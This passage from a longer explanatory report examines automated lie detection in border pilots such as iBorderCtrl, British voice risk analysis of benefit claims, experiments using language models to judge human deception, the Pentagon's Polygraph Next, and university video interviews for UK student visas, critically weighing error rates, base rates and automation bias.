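Her case also points to a weakness in the calculation above, which treats the averages as shares of people. If they are shares of answers, the number of travellers under suspicion depends on how many answers must be judged false to trigger a check. For the reporter, a quarter was enough. In the nine tests, the detector judged more than a quarter of the answers false for four of the nine truth-tellers, and at least a quarter for eight of the nine liars. With those rates and a 5% base rate, it would flag 44 liars and 422 honest people among 1,000 travellers, so 9.5% of the flagged people would be lying. Nine people per group are too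 few to trust the exact figures, but a system that sends nearly half of all travellers for further checks would not speed up border crossings.

### Whether a human check makes a flag harmless

The project's defence was that a flag led only to a check by a human. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project's final summary on the EU's research portal, describes the risk classification as support for the guard's decision. If that is how it works, a false flag delays an honest traveller by a few minutes. TNO, a Dutch research institute, makes a similar case for a later border tool in its 2026 statement *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS*. TNO argues that a border interview is not a trial, so a method can be useful there without the accuracy a court would demand.

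This is a reasonable defence where the guard can check the fact. If the software flags an answer about the contents of a suitcase, the guard can open the suitcase. But the detector was also meant to assess answers about the purpose of a trip or the length of a stay, which are harder to verify at a border post. The guard then has to decide whether to believe the traveller, knowing that the software has classified the answer as false but not why.

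Minkin and Brandner argue that such a tool is justified only if it is more accurate than the guards it advises. Otherwise it may lead them to wrong decisions, since people tend to defer to automated output, a tendency known as automation bias. They compare the detector's 74.6% accuracy with an average of 76.7% for trained parole officers in an earlier study. The comparison is weak because the two figures come from different experiments, and the research on human lie detection described earlier found little difference in skill between individuals. A better test would compare guards' decisions with and without the score, but the project has published no such comparison.

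The Hungarian policeman evidently did not feel bound by the score. That is mildly reassuring, though neither the pilot nor the Nogales trial could show what guards would do in regular use. But since nobody did the further checks, the mistake went uncorrected. That might matter later, because the project had an analysis tool that searched the collected data for patterns to use in assessing risk.

Travellers could not correct a mistake themselves. The Intercept notes that guards could refuse entry to people they considered dangerous, and that most of these people would never learn whether the avatar interview had played a part. Having a guard make the decision protects travellers much less if they do not know what the guard was told.

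The project's second defence was that participation was voluntary. According to The Intercept, the project argued on its website that problems of discrimination and human dignity therefore could not occur. But consent has no effect on error rates. If the detector wrongly flags women more often than men, it will also do so among volunteers. Participation would also be less voluntary in regular use if refusing the interview meant a longer queue or closer scrutiny from the guard.

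### The lawsuit over the project's documents

Sources disagree about basic facts of the pilots. Warin (2019), in *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe*, reported that for nine months travellers at three borders could choose to have a video call with the virtual guard. CPO Magazine quotes the project's website as inviting travellers to take part at selected crossings to simulate real conditions. But the European Commission stated in *Parliamentary question* (2020), a written answer to the European Parliament, that the trials had involved only project staff and that the project had never planned to pilot a working system. The Intercept's reporter was not on the staff, and the project's own summary describes "extensive piloting tests" in three countries. The Commission may have had different trials in mind, but its answer is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

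The summary calls the pilots' results promising but gives no figures. More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still could not obtain the reports on the pilots, though it did get other documents, which were heavily redacted.

The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the iBorderCtrl grant, released some of the project's documents in January 2019 and withheld the rest. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, sued the agency that March to obtain them. The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021) deals with the rule that lets EU bodies withhold documents to protect a company's commercial interests, and with whether the public interest should override it.

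On 15 December 2021, the court ruled partly in Breyer's favour. Breyer explains in *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research* that the agency had to release assessments of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection in general, but could keep secret whatever concerned iBorderCtrl in particular, including the risk of false positives and the reports on the project's results. The court thought the public's interest was sufficiently protected because the participants had to publish scientific findings within four years. AlgorithmWatch reports that one document Breyer received is almost entirely blacked out, including a part headed "Ethical implications of false positives".

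Breyer appealed, and the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. According to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt, the judges nevertheless found two errors in the General Court's ruling. The General Court had argued that EU institutions and member states could ask for the results, but they would have to keep them confidential, so their access is no substitute for public access. It had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that this duty doesn't prove the participants complied with it, or justify refusing documents that would let people check. Neither error changed the outcome, because the General Court had added both arguments only for completeness.

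The public still does not know how many honest travellers the detector flagged in the pilots, and it is possible that nobody counted them. Breyer says the responsible EU commissioner had to admit in reply to his parliamentary questions that the project had not evaluated the error rate. But in its answer of March 2020, the Commission said only that detailed results were not yet available. If the project never established which travellers were lying, it could not have calculated an error rate.

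No border authority is known to have adopted iBorderCtrl, although one of its internal reports stated the aim of "quick real world deployment" once the funding ended. The EU's AI Act did not ban such tools at borders. The EU also contributed €7.9 million to a successor project, which ran from 2018 to 2021 according to AlgorithmWatch's *TRESSPASS*. Its interview tool recorded posture, head movements and small facial expressions while a human guard asked the questions. TNO, which developed the tool with the company VicarVision, told the Dutch journalists' platform Investico that the tool detected physical behaviour, not lies. TNO now says the guard must direct the conversation and the analysis should focus on what people say, with physical behaviour secondary.

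When a member of the European Parliament asked about that tool in 2026, Magnus Brunner, the EU's migration commissioner, replied that the Commission had never funded projects "specifically developing" lie detectors for border checks, according to *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut* (Bonini, August 2026). For iBorderCtrl, that is true only in the sense that the project developed other things besides the component that judged travellers' answers, which its developers called the Automatic Deception Detection System.

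## Voice analysis on British benefit phone lines

Several years before the AVATAR and iBorderCtrl trials, British councils analysed the voices of people claiming help with rent or council tax, the local property tax. The technique, voice risk analysis, combined a scripted telephone interview with software that was supposed to detect stress. Councils could settle a claim almost at once if the caller was rated low risk, and made further checks if the caller was rated high risk, whereas the kiosk's flags at Nogales played no part in any decision.

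The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry responsible for benefits, took the idea of voice analysis from the insurance industry. The London borough of Harrow began a trial in May 2007, and six more councils followed that year. A second round, from 2008, covered 24 councils. *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010), a study for the department, describes how four of those councils ran the calls.

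### One call, from the form to the decision

Claimants first filled in the usual paper form. Staff used it to exclude complicated claims, such as those from students, the self-employed and people from abroad. They also used it to exclude claimants who were very elderly or had a learning disability or mental health problem. The remaining claimants were easier to assess than claimants in general.

Most councils gave some notice of the call. Barking and Dagenham sent a letter explaining the trial and asking claimants to ring for an appointment, and Coventry sometimes sent a text message the day before. At the start of the call the operator read out a message about voice risk analysis. Few people seem to have taken it in, since most claimants interviewed for the study did not know that software had analysed their voices.

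The operator began with harmless questions, such as the claimant's name and address, which the software used to set a baseline. The operator then asked about income, savings and the claimant's partner. If the software rated an answer as risky, a message flashed on the operator's screen and a beep sounded in the earpiece. Under the script, the operator could not challenge the answer or ask for more detail, so the claimant heard only the next question.

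At the end, the operator put the claimant on hold and chose a rating. As well as the beeps, operators considered how many "behaviours" they had counted, such as playing for time, nervous laughter or aggression, and drew on their experience of benefit claims. Staff at a call centre run by Capita, the outsourcing company that supplied the software, said they had at first needed at least six behaviours and three alerts for a high-risk rating. Later they used more discretion, and three behaviours and one alert on the same subject could be enough to worry them.

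Low-risk claims went on a fast track. Aberdeen's quickest took 23 minutes from the call to the end of processing, compared with six to eight weeks under the old system. For a high-risk claim, the council could ask for documents, visit the claimant at home, hold a formal interview or arrange a second call, in which the operator could ask probing questions freely. If doubts remained after the second call, the case went to fraud investigators. In Barking and Dagenham, claimants had 24 hours to ring back for the second call. If they did not, the council sent a letter offering another chance before it cancelled the claim.

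The second call was a sensible way to escalate, but some second calls were needed only because the first was so rigid. If operators had been free to ask follow-up questions, a claimant who had misunderstood a question could have cleared it up in seconds. Some subjects had only one question, so operators had to judge the risk from a single answer. Staff suggested adding a button that would bring up a few more questions on the same subject.

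According to Adams and colleagues, operators thought that talking by phone helped most in bringing out important information, followed by the script and then the behaviours. Operators trusted the beeps least because background noise could set them off and some seemed random.

### What the software was supposed to measure

The department said on its website that the system measured "physiological levels of voice stress", according to *Purnell’s Lie Detector*, a post on Ministry of Truth, a British blog that followed the trials closely. The Conversation explains that voice stress analysis relies on the idea that arousal tenses the muscles, which then vibrate faster and raise the pitch of the voice. Makers of older products claimed to detect a tiny muscle tremor in speech, but speech scientists have found no evidence of that tremor in the voice. Nemesysco, the Israeli company behind the software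 in the British trials, said its method was different and could recognise a wide range of emotions and mental states.

Measuring stress would not have been enough to find liars, as Vaux (2008) objected in *Voice risk analysis makes claiming benefits more stressful* while the trials were still expanding. An honest housing benefit claimant may be stressed because they fear losing the rent money. The baseline also had the same weakness as AVATAR's, because it was taken before the worrying questions.

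Two Swedish phoneticians, Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda, examined the method described in Nemesysco's patents and, in findings published in 2007, doubted that the software even measured stress. Ministry of Truth's *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities* summarises their finding that the software first degrades the recording so much that it loses almost all the useful information in the speech. It then calculates a few basic statistics from two arbitrarily defined kinds of digitisation artefact, which are features created when a computer turns a continuous sound wave into numbers. Lacerda argued in a later paper that this made the calibration pointless, because if the measurements have no established connection with emotion, neither does a departure from the baseline.

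The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats* reports that Eriksson and Lacerda placed the product "at the astrology end of the validity spectrum". The journal's publisher withdrew their article from its website after Nemesysco threatened to sue for libel, a threat that did not address the technical criticism.

A patent may not describe everything in the finished product, so experiments matter too. Ministry of Truth cites two independent tests, published in 2006 and 2007, both with negative results. Elkins, later one of AVATAR's developers, also found the software's own verdicts no better than chance, though three of its underlying measurements did differ between liars and truth-tellers. An earlier study for the US Department of Defense had likewise found patterns by fitting rules to answers already known to be true or false. But its rule for scripted questions used eight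 of the nine measurements, while its rule for more realistic questioning used only four, and the researchers doubted that either would work on new data. Elkins's finding about the three measurements calls for the same caution until someone repeats it.

### What the department found

The department published its evaluation, *The application of Voice Risk Analysis within the Benefits System*, in November 2010. Ministry of Truth quotes the results, which cover 23 council trials. The last column of the table follows from the others:

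| Type of call | Trials | Strong positive result | Weak positive result | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of an existing claim | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Change of circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New claim | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

The evaluation concluded that the evidence was "not compelling enough" to recommend the technique. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011) reports that the department decided not to use the technique because it could not conclude that the technique worked "effectively and consistently" on benefit claims. A spokeswoman also said it was not very good value for money. According to The Irish Times, the first round of trials cost £460,000 and the second £1.7 million, and the evaluation drew on 45,000 calls. That comes to roughly £40 to £50 a call, depending on whether the calls include those from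 the first round.

To check the ratings, councils followed up high-risk claims and a random sample of just under 10% of the low-risk ones. Coventry and Doncaster also took part in a blind trial to test whether operators who expected to find a problem were more likely to find one. In the trial, a visiting officer checked claims without knowing what the claimant had said on the first call.

These checks could show whether a claimant was getting the right amount of money, but not whether an overpayment came from a lie, a forgotten pay rise or the council's own mistake. The trials therefore measured only how well the process found incorrect claims.

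The blog Ministry of Truth obtained the department's data through a freedom of information request. Across all the trials, about 51% of the high-risk claims that councils checked were wrong, compared with about 22% of the low-risk ones. The blog's explanation makes clear that its two overall figures, 51% and 78%, are the shares of high-risk and low-risk ratings that were correct, although it calls them sensitivity and specificity. On these figures, claims rated high-risk were more likely to be wrong than those rated low-risk, but about half of the high-risk ratings were mistaken.

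The difference between the high-risk and low-risk groups may be smaller than it looks. In the second round, councils fully investigated 1,634 high-risk claimants but did not follow up another 1,390. Staff told the blog that many of these were obviously genuine, and that a good number were elderly people on fixed incomes. If all 1,390 were genuine, and 51% of the investigated claims were wrong, only about 28% of high-risk claimants had an incorrect claim, not much more than the 22% in the low-risk group. About one in 19 of those investigated had been getting too little money.

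The share of overpaid claimants whom the process rated high risk (sensitivity in the usual sense) was much lower than 51% in the two boroughs with published counts. Lambeth identified 192 overpaid claimants in the first round and had rated 29 of them (15%) high risk. Harrow identified 90 over both rounds and had rated 16 (18%) high risk. If these boroughs checked only a sample of their low-risk claimants, the true figures were even lower. In regular use, the missed claims would have gone straight to payment.

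Results also varied widely between sites. In the best trial, more than 90% of high-risk ratings were correct, and in the worst only 10 to 15% were. A council could not know how accurate its own ratings were without repeatedly checking its low-risk claims, which would use up some of the savings from the fast track. Some of the data were unreliable too. The department's file recorded 297 calls for the whole trial in Windsor and Maidenhead, but the council had counted 403 in the first six months.

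Even the five strong results are little evidence that the software worked, because no trial tested it separately. The blog Ministry of Truth pointed out during the trials that the department needed two comparison groups, one using only the software and the other only the interview techniques. The department's evaluation found the scripts and training successful but, by its own account, did not explicitly consider the technology's effectiveness. Council staff told the blog that Capita blamed the operators for the poor results, a claim that a comparison group could also have helped to test.

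### Who withdrew, and why

Supporters also argued that the software could reduce false claims even if it was inaccurate, because some people will tell the truth or withdraw a false claim if they believe a machine can catch them lying. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect. According to Benefits and Work (2005), an advice organisation, insurers were already reporting such withdrawals before the benefit trials.

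Harrow's reported savings relied heavily on this effect. TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers* puts the savings at £336,711 and says that 43 of the 119 claimants rated high risk had been receiving incorrect payments, but the department's data contain only the 16 mentioned above. Ministry of Truth traces an earlier estimate of £420,000 to Harrow's assumption that two groups would otherwise have tried to cheat: 132 people who refused to complete the assessment, and 500 low-risk claimants who reported that their circumstances had changed and they no longer needed benefits.

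The second assumption is particularly weak. People find work or move in with a partner, and a call from the council is an obvious time to mention it. A telephone review without voice analysis would have picked up many of the same changes.

The 132 refusals are harder to interpret. At least some of these people were probably dishonest, since someone who had invented a low income would have good reason to hang up. But Adams and colleagues also found innocent reasons for not finishing a call in the councils they studied. Some people ran out of time, and a few refused on principle to deal with a claim by phone. Potential claimants in their focus groups worried that being nervous would get them rated high-risk. People with speech difficulties had more reason to worry. In STAMMA's *Worries over Voice Risk Analysis to combat crime*, an insurance broker who stammers describes the fear that getting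 stuck on a word could make a caller look like a criminal.

The department's research was meant to find out whether the calls put off people with valid claims, but it could not distinguish frightened claimants from dishonest ones. The records supplied to the interviewers contained few or no claimants who had withdrawn, and few or no honest claimants with a high-risk rating. All 43 claimants they interviewed had low-risk ratings. None said that voice analysis would stop them claiming, but they were the people least likely to have had a bad experience.

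A better trial would have given the warning to a random half of callers and compared how many in each half withdrew. Officers could then have contacted those who withdrew, offered them a claim by post and checked whether they were entitled to the money. Without such checks, a council can't tell how much of its recorded saving comes from deterring fraud and how much from frightening eligible tenants out of claiming.

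### Council tax discounts in Southwark

Capita kept selling the system to councils after the department had rejected it. About two years later, the London borough of Southwark was using it to check council tax discounts for people who live alone. The council said the scheme had caught nearly 4,000 fraudsters and saved more than £1.4 million in four months, or about £350 per fraudster. The blog Ministry of Truth argued that the number of fraudsters was implausibly high, because Southwark had just under 40,000 single-person households and the claim implied fraud in about one in ten of them.

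Southwark told callers it was recording and monitoring the call to detect fraud, but did not specifically mention voice analysis, according to HuffPost UK. Fear of a lie detector can therefore explain the savings only if callers had heard about it elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that staff asked thousands of people who else lived in their home, and some said another adult had moved in. That would justify ending the discount, but reporting a new housemate late is not always fraud.

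Bloodworth's *Three things you should know about benefit fraud 'lie detector' tests* reports that 24 of 200 councils surveyed by the campaign group False Economy said they had used the software or were considering it. Harrow, the first council to try it, had stopped by the time of the survey. No council is known to have published a comparison of the same telephone checks with and without the software, and it is unclear whether any council still uses it in late 2026.

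## Experiments on whether newer AI can tell lies from truth

The voice software in the British trials and the face-reading network in iBorderCtrl are both older than today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models can process a whole transcript, and some can process video. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, models that were simply asked for a verdict did about as well as people, who correctly tell lies from truth 54% of the time. Programs trained on examples of lies scored higher, but mainly on material unlike an immigration or benefits interview.

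### Language models as judges

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Google's gemini-1.5-flash judged recordings of people. Some speakers answered questions about cheating, and others gave true or false opinions of their friends. The researchers told the model to play various characters, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, but this made no meaningful difference. Its best overall accuracy was 57.7%, on the statements about friends. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account of the work from the researchers' university, reports that in another experiment the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Higley counts more than 19,000 AI participants, but they were all the same model, which Google has since replaced.

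In a later test, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) gave 700 written statements to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and two from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements were 200 hotel reviews, 200 opinions about friends, 121 transcripts from court trials and 179 interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The false reviews and opinions were written or spoken for research, and the researchers knew which students had cheated. The labels for the trial transcripts depended on the outcome in court, which is weaker proof of whether someone lied.

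Four models each judged 700 statements, of which 416 were true. They followed instructions based on seven theories of deception and were tested with and without extracts from research papers. The extracts did not help. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, lower than the 59% a program would have scored by calling every statement true. Without the extracts, the models recognised 62.1% of the truths and 43.8% of the lies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate, but it was also the most inclined to answer "true", which may explain part of its lead.

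Stronger models may do better, but no published experiment is known to have tested the leading models of late 2026. Earlier progress did not solve the problem. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that models designed to reason step by step were less inclined than other models to believe statements, but still more inclined than people. Several advanced models of the time, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognizing truths but poor at recognizing lies.

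Programs trained on labelled examples score higher. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 models that classified written or transcribed statements. Their average accuracy, adjusted to an even mix of lies and truths, was 74.4%. Large language models did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical methods, although the review's literature search ended in March 2025.

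The score falls when a lie is part of a mostly true account, such as an application with one false detail. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the best program, a version of Llama 3 trained for the task, scored 64%. Another program in the same test recognised 62% of the truths and 62% of the lies.

### Calling everyone honest, or everyone a liar

A model can have a strong tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the statement. The 2026 experiment by Markowitz and Levine shows how easily instructions can change this tendency. Truth-default theory holds that people are mostly honest and usually believe one another. The verifiability approach holds that honest people offer details that somebody could check. The theory of details and complications expects true accounts to be fuller and less tidy. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 hypothetical applicants,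 of whom 20 are lying:

| Theory in the instructions | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Honest people flagged, of 980 | Liars flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 88.7% | 12.8% | 111 | 3 |
| Details and complications | 54.8% | 64.6% | 443 | 13 |
| Verifiability approach | 39.4% | 78.3% | 594 | 16 |

Under all three sets of instructions, between 2% and 3% of the flagged people would be lying, compared with 2% of all applicants. The flags would be nearly worthless, but the three sets would affect applicants very differently.

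A model that leans towards "true" flags few honest people but misses most liars, and a caseworker might wrongly treat the lack of a flag as evidence of honesty. A model that leans towards "false" casts suspicion on most honest applicants. With the verifiability instructions, the people most at risk would probably be those who fled without documents and can offer few details that anyone could check.

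Overall accuracy was 57.9% with truth-default theory and 55.2% with the verifiability approach, so an agency could not use it to tell these models apart. The agency would need separate accuracy figures for lies and truths, and new ones whenever a contractor changed the instructions.

The kind of statement also matters. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that models of the GPT-4 generation classified 67% to 99% of statements as true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. The models in the 2026 experiment, however, often classified students' denials of cheating as lies. In the larger set of those interviews, 94 of the 112 students were honest. Under five of the seven theories, without the research extracts, the models classified between 65% and 76% of the honest denials as lies. These interviews are the closest material in the test to a screening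 interview, because the students were answering questions from someone who might suspect them.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found the opposite tendency in GPT-4o and a large version of Llama 3, which tended to answer "true" across seven sets of statements. The paper suggests this may be because language models rely on whether a claim is plausible. If so, applicants with true but unusual stories would be at a disadvantage, and liars with ordinary stories would benefit.

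### A video model for job applicants

*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (Suen, Hung and colleagues, posted May 2026) describes neural networks trained on video interviews with 121 applicants to a Taiwanese company. Each applicant answered five questions on a phone, with no interviewer present. The networks used facial expressions and head movements to predict four scores, two for honest self-presentation and two for deceptive behaviour, such as inventing achievements or hiding something unflattering.

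The true scores came from a questionnaire that applicants completed after the interview, in which they rated their own behaviour. The researchers promised that the employer would not see the questionnaire, which gave applicants less reason to lie, but nobody checked what applicants had said in the interview. The networks never classified individual interview answers as true or false, so the study has no accuracy figures for lies and truths.

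The predicted scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 with the applicants' own scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures probably have the same flaw as iBorderCtrl's 95%, because the test data included people who were also in the training data. The researchers cut each interview into 11 five-minute clips that started one minute apart, so neighbouring clips shared four minutes of video. They split the 1,331 clips at random into training and test data.

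On 30 new applicants, the correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.72. The networks explained roughly 28% to 52% of the variance among these applicants, compared with 79% to 92% in the first test. They still did better than the human interviewers, whose correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.15. But 30 people is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the networks' lowest correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.75.

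It is also unclear what the networks detected. Suen and colleagues used another program to estimate the applicants' personalities from their faces, and those it rated as more neurotic and less extraverted reported inventing more. The networks may therefore have learned partly to recognise anxious or reserved people. If so, using them at a border would mean flagging nervous travellers. Suen and colleagues recommend using the predictions to guide follow-up questions rather than treating them as definitive conclusions.

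### Why high scores may not carry over to a border or benefits office

In 38% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth but could not verify the individual statements. Only 12% used tasks that allowed verification, such as describing a video. Models scored about six percentage points higher on the unverified assignments, possibly because instructed lies and truths are easier to tell apart than those in real life. Volunteers who invent a story for a few pounds have little reason to rehearse it or fear the result. Honest applicants do have reason to be afraid, but most experiments include no one in their position.

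Training and testing a program on material from the same setting can also inflate its score. About a quarter of the reports, for example, used the same collection of hotel reviews. Its genuine reviews came from a travel website and its false ones from paid online workers, so a program can score well by learning how the two groups write differently, without learning anything about lying. When researchers trained models on one collection and tested them on another, accuracy fell by nearly five points on average, and in some earlier studies it fell to the level of guessing. One program trained on other kinds of lies recognised 76% of the truths but only 35% of the lies in *When lies are mostly truthful*. The material is also limited in language, since 82% of the reports used only English data.

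Lies are usually far more common in experiments than among applicants. If a program recognised 74.4% of both lies and truths, and 2% of applicants were lying, only about 6% of the applicants it flagged would be lying. The models in the review also adjusted poorly when lies and truths were unevenly mixed. When nine in ten statements were of the same kind, their average accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

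### Judging manner and checking content

A language model that has only a transcript can examine what an applicant says, but it cannot see the applicant's manner or check the statements against records. Markowitz and Levine acknowledge that their experiment excluded evidence and confessions, the two best ways of detecting lies.

What people say is still a better guide than how they look. According to Markowitz and Levine, researchers in the field regard the amount of detail as the best-supported sign of honesty and have little faith in emotions that supposedly leak through the face. In their experiment, instructions about details and complications also gave better results than instructions about leaked emotion, but the test included no faces, which was bound to favour them. Loconte and colleagues put accuracy at about 70% when trained people score the content of a statement, and at about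 60% for counting checkable details alone. They suggest that software could do this scoring for a human assessor instead of giving a verdict.

Checking the content of applicants' answers against records still has the advantage that an official can ask the applicant about a mismatch. But none of these experiments measured how often a mismatch turns out to be a lie, so a program that compares answers with records needs its own test for false positives.

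### What people do with a machine's verdict

These systems are often defended on the grounds that a human makes the final decision, but that defence depends on how people respond to the machine. Automation bias would lead them to accept its accusations of lying, but in the experiments people sometimes rejected them.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, collected true and false statements about weekend plans from 768 people. They used the statements to train BERT, an older Google language model, which recognised 81% of the lies and 53% of the truths. Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They knew that half of the statements were lies, they earned a bonus for a correct answer, and they knew that an accusation could cost the writer money.

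Without the tool, judges accused the writer 19% of the time and were right in 46% of cases, no better than guessing. In another group, judges could buy the tool's verdict for five pence, and about a third did. Those buyers accused the writer 58% of the time overall and 85% of the time when the verdict was "lie". Judges who received the verdict without asking for it accused the writer only 40% of the time when it was "lie".

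To test whether the buyers were just more suspicious people, the researchers let another group ask for the verdict but then withheld it. Those who asked made accusations 28% of the time and those who did not ask 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. The verdict itself therefore seems to account for most of the rise.

Without the tool, judges accused about 23% of honest writers. The figures above imply that buyers accused more than 40%, assuming they responded to a given verdict the same way whether or not the writer was honest.

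Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found more resistance in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They showed 373 people ten statements each, drawn from a pool of 406 about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, with verdicts from an invented AI tool. The tool was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Participants gave their own judgement on a 100-point scale from lie to truth. When the tool called a statement a lie, they moved an average of 19 points towards the "truth" end of the scale, and further when the tool was more confident. When it called a statement true, they moved only five points towards the "lie" end.

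People using the good tool did worse than the tool alone. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a true statement would get a higher truth score than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The good tool scored 0.90 alone, but people using it scored 0.76. People using the poor tool did not score significantly better than it did alone. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, in which a program was right 69% of the time, but human corrections reduced its accuracy to chance.

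The results conflict less than they seem to. In both newer experiments, people who received a verdict without asking for it often rejected an accusation of lying, while those who had paid for a verdict usually followed it. Caseworkers who choose to open a risk score may be more like the buyers, and those who see a flag on every file may be more like the people who hadn't asked. This is only an analogy, because the participants were members of the public with no case file or manager. A caseworker who has to justify ignoring a flag might follow it more often than either group did.

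Rejecting an accusation was also wrong more often in these experiments than it would be in an office, because about half of the statements were lies. Where nearly all applicants are honest, reluctance to accuse would usually be right. A human check is most useful if the official is free to reject the AI's flag and has other evidence to consider.

### The Pentagon's new polygraph

Officials remain interested in lie detection despite weak evidence that it works. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* reports that the US airport security agency spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 training staff to spot suspicious behaviour, including fleeting facial expressions, without first validating the method scientifically.

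In 2026 the Pentagon asked for $30.3 million over five years, including $6.42 million for 2027, for a programme called Polygraph Next, according to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). Congress had not approved the request when the article appeared in September. The money would go to the agency that runs federal background checks, which wants contactless sensors, and AI to score their readings, for vetting staff and finding insider threats. The Pentagon chose two companies to build prototypes in 2023. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and the other's device tracks head movement, skin temperature and pore activity.

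Experts told MIT Technology Review that AI would add uncertainty to an already weak test. Critics quoted in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) also warned of compounded errors and possible civil liberties violations.

When Defense News asked about such criticisms, the agency said its current research did not involve generative AI, large language models, voice analysis or the analysis of facial expressions. It said it would keep watching those technologies in case they became useful. Sternstein notes that the reply did not address other AI models, described in Pentagon slides, that were meant to find "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language.

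## Automated credibility interviews for British student visas

Automated interviews are already in everyday use for foreigners who want to study in Britain, whereas the border kiosks and the virtual border guard never got beyond trials. Universities run these interviews, not the government. Before applying for a visa, foreign students need a Confirmation of Acceptance for Studies (CAS), an electronic record that a university creates when it agrees to sponsor them. Before issuing a CAS, some universities ask applicants to answer questions on video, to check that they really want to study and that the person on the screen is the applicant.

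### Why universities screen their own applicants

A university needs a Home Office licence to sponsor foreign students. Under the Home Office's *Student Sponsor Guidance* (2026), it must do "all it can to ensure that prospective students are genuine students".

UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI), the part of the Home Office that decides visa applications, also assesses each university once a year. One measure is the share of the university's sponsored applicants whom UKVI refused over the previous 12 months. For assessments requested since 1 June 2026, that share has to be below 5%, down from the earlier limit of 10%.

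The Home Office's *Student sponsor compliance (accessible)* (2026) sets out the penalties. A university at 5% or above normally gets a red rating, an action plan lasting at least a year and a cut of at least 10% in the number of students it may sponsor. It also gets a final warning. If it gets a second red rating in any of its next five assessments, it normally loses its licence. A university between 4% and 5% gets an amber rating and cannot expand its numbers. UKVI may be more lenient in the first assessment under the new rules.

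The Home Office argued in *Universities face ban on international students over visa abuse* (2026) that high refusal rates suggest some universities have not checked their applicants carefully enough. That is fair if the refusals are right, but UKVI does not reconsider individual visa decisions when it assesses a university. It disregards a refusal only if the applicant has successfully challenged it through administrative review, according to The PIE News' *Home Office issues amendment after The PIE reports on BCA blind spot* (2026). Universities therefore have to predict what UKVI will decide, even when its decision is wrong.

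The new limit is strict. Qualification Check, a company that verifies qualifications, cites official statistics showing that UKVI refused 13.1% of sponsored study applications in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6% in the second. It warns against reading the recent rise in refusals as evidence of more fraud. Times Higher Education's *UK student visa refusal rates rise amid falling applicant numbers* puts refusal rates at 1% for Chinese applicants, 21% for Nigerians and 39% for Pakistanis.

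Suppose a university has 1,000 decided applications and 35 refusals, a rate of 3.5%. It then sponsors 100 more applicants from Nigeria, and UKVI refuses 21 of them. The rate rises to 56 in 1,100, or 5.1%, and the university's rating goes from green to red, even though 79 of the 100 got their visas. Fee income gives universities a reason to sponsor more applicants, but one close to the limit has good reason to turn away people who would probably have got visas.

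A university can even withdraw a CAS after the student has applied for the visa, because UKVI does not count a CAS withdrawn before the decision. Dickinson (2026) reports in *Who pays the price when universities cancel offers to protect refusal rates?* that withdrawals accounted for 10.5% of study visa applications in the first half of 2026, up from 2.3% a year earlier. Among Pakistani applicants the share was 40.9%. Universities told the Financial Times that revoked offers were the main cause. One man wrote on Reddit that a university had withdrawn his wife's CAS a week after she gave her fingerprints and photograph, because it thought UKVI might refuse her, and had not explained why it thought so.

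### One interview on CAS Shield

CAS Shield is a widely used platform for these checks. Its maker, Enroly, claims in an undated company profile that one in five UK universities rely on it. The University of Essex's applicant guide, *Student route*, describes the interview.

Essex invites some applicants to record an interview before it issues a CAS. The interview is automated, so they can do it whenever it suits them. The questions cover the course and the university, the reasons for choosing Britain, career plans, money, travel and accommodation. Essex does not disclose whether the platform picks questions at random or asks everyone the same ones. The process includes identity checks, and university staff then watch the recording and make the final assessment. If they are satisfied, the CAS application goes ahead. If they have doubts, they may invite the applicant to record a second interview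 or reject the application.

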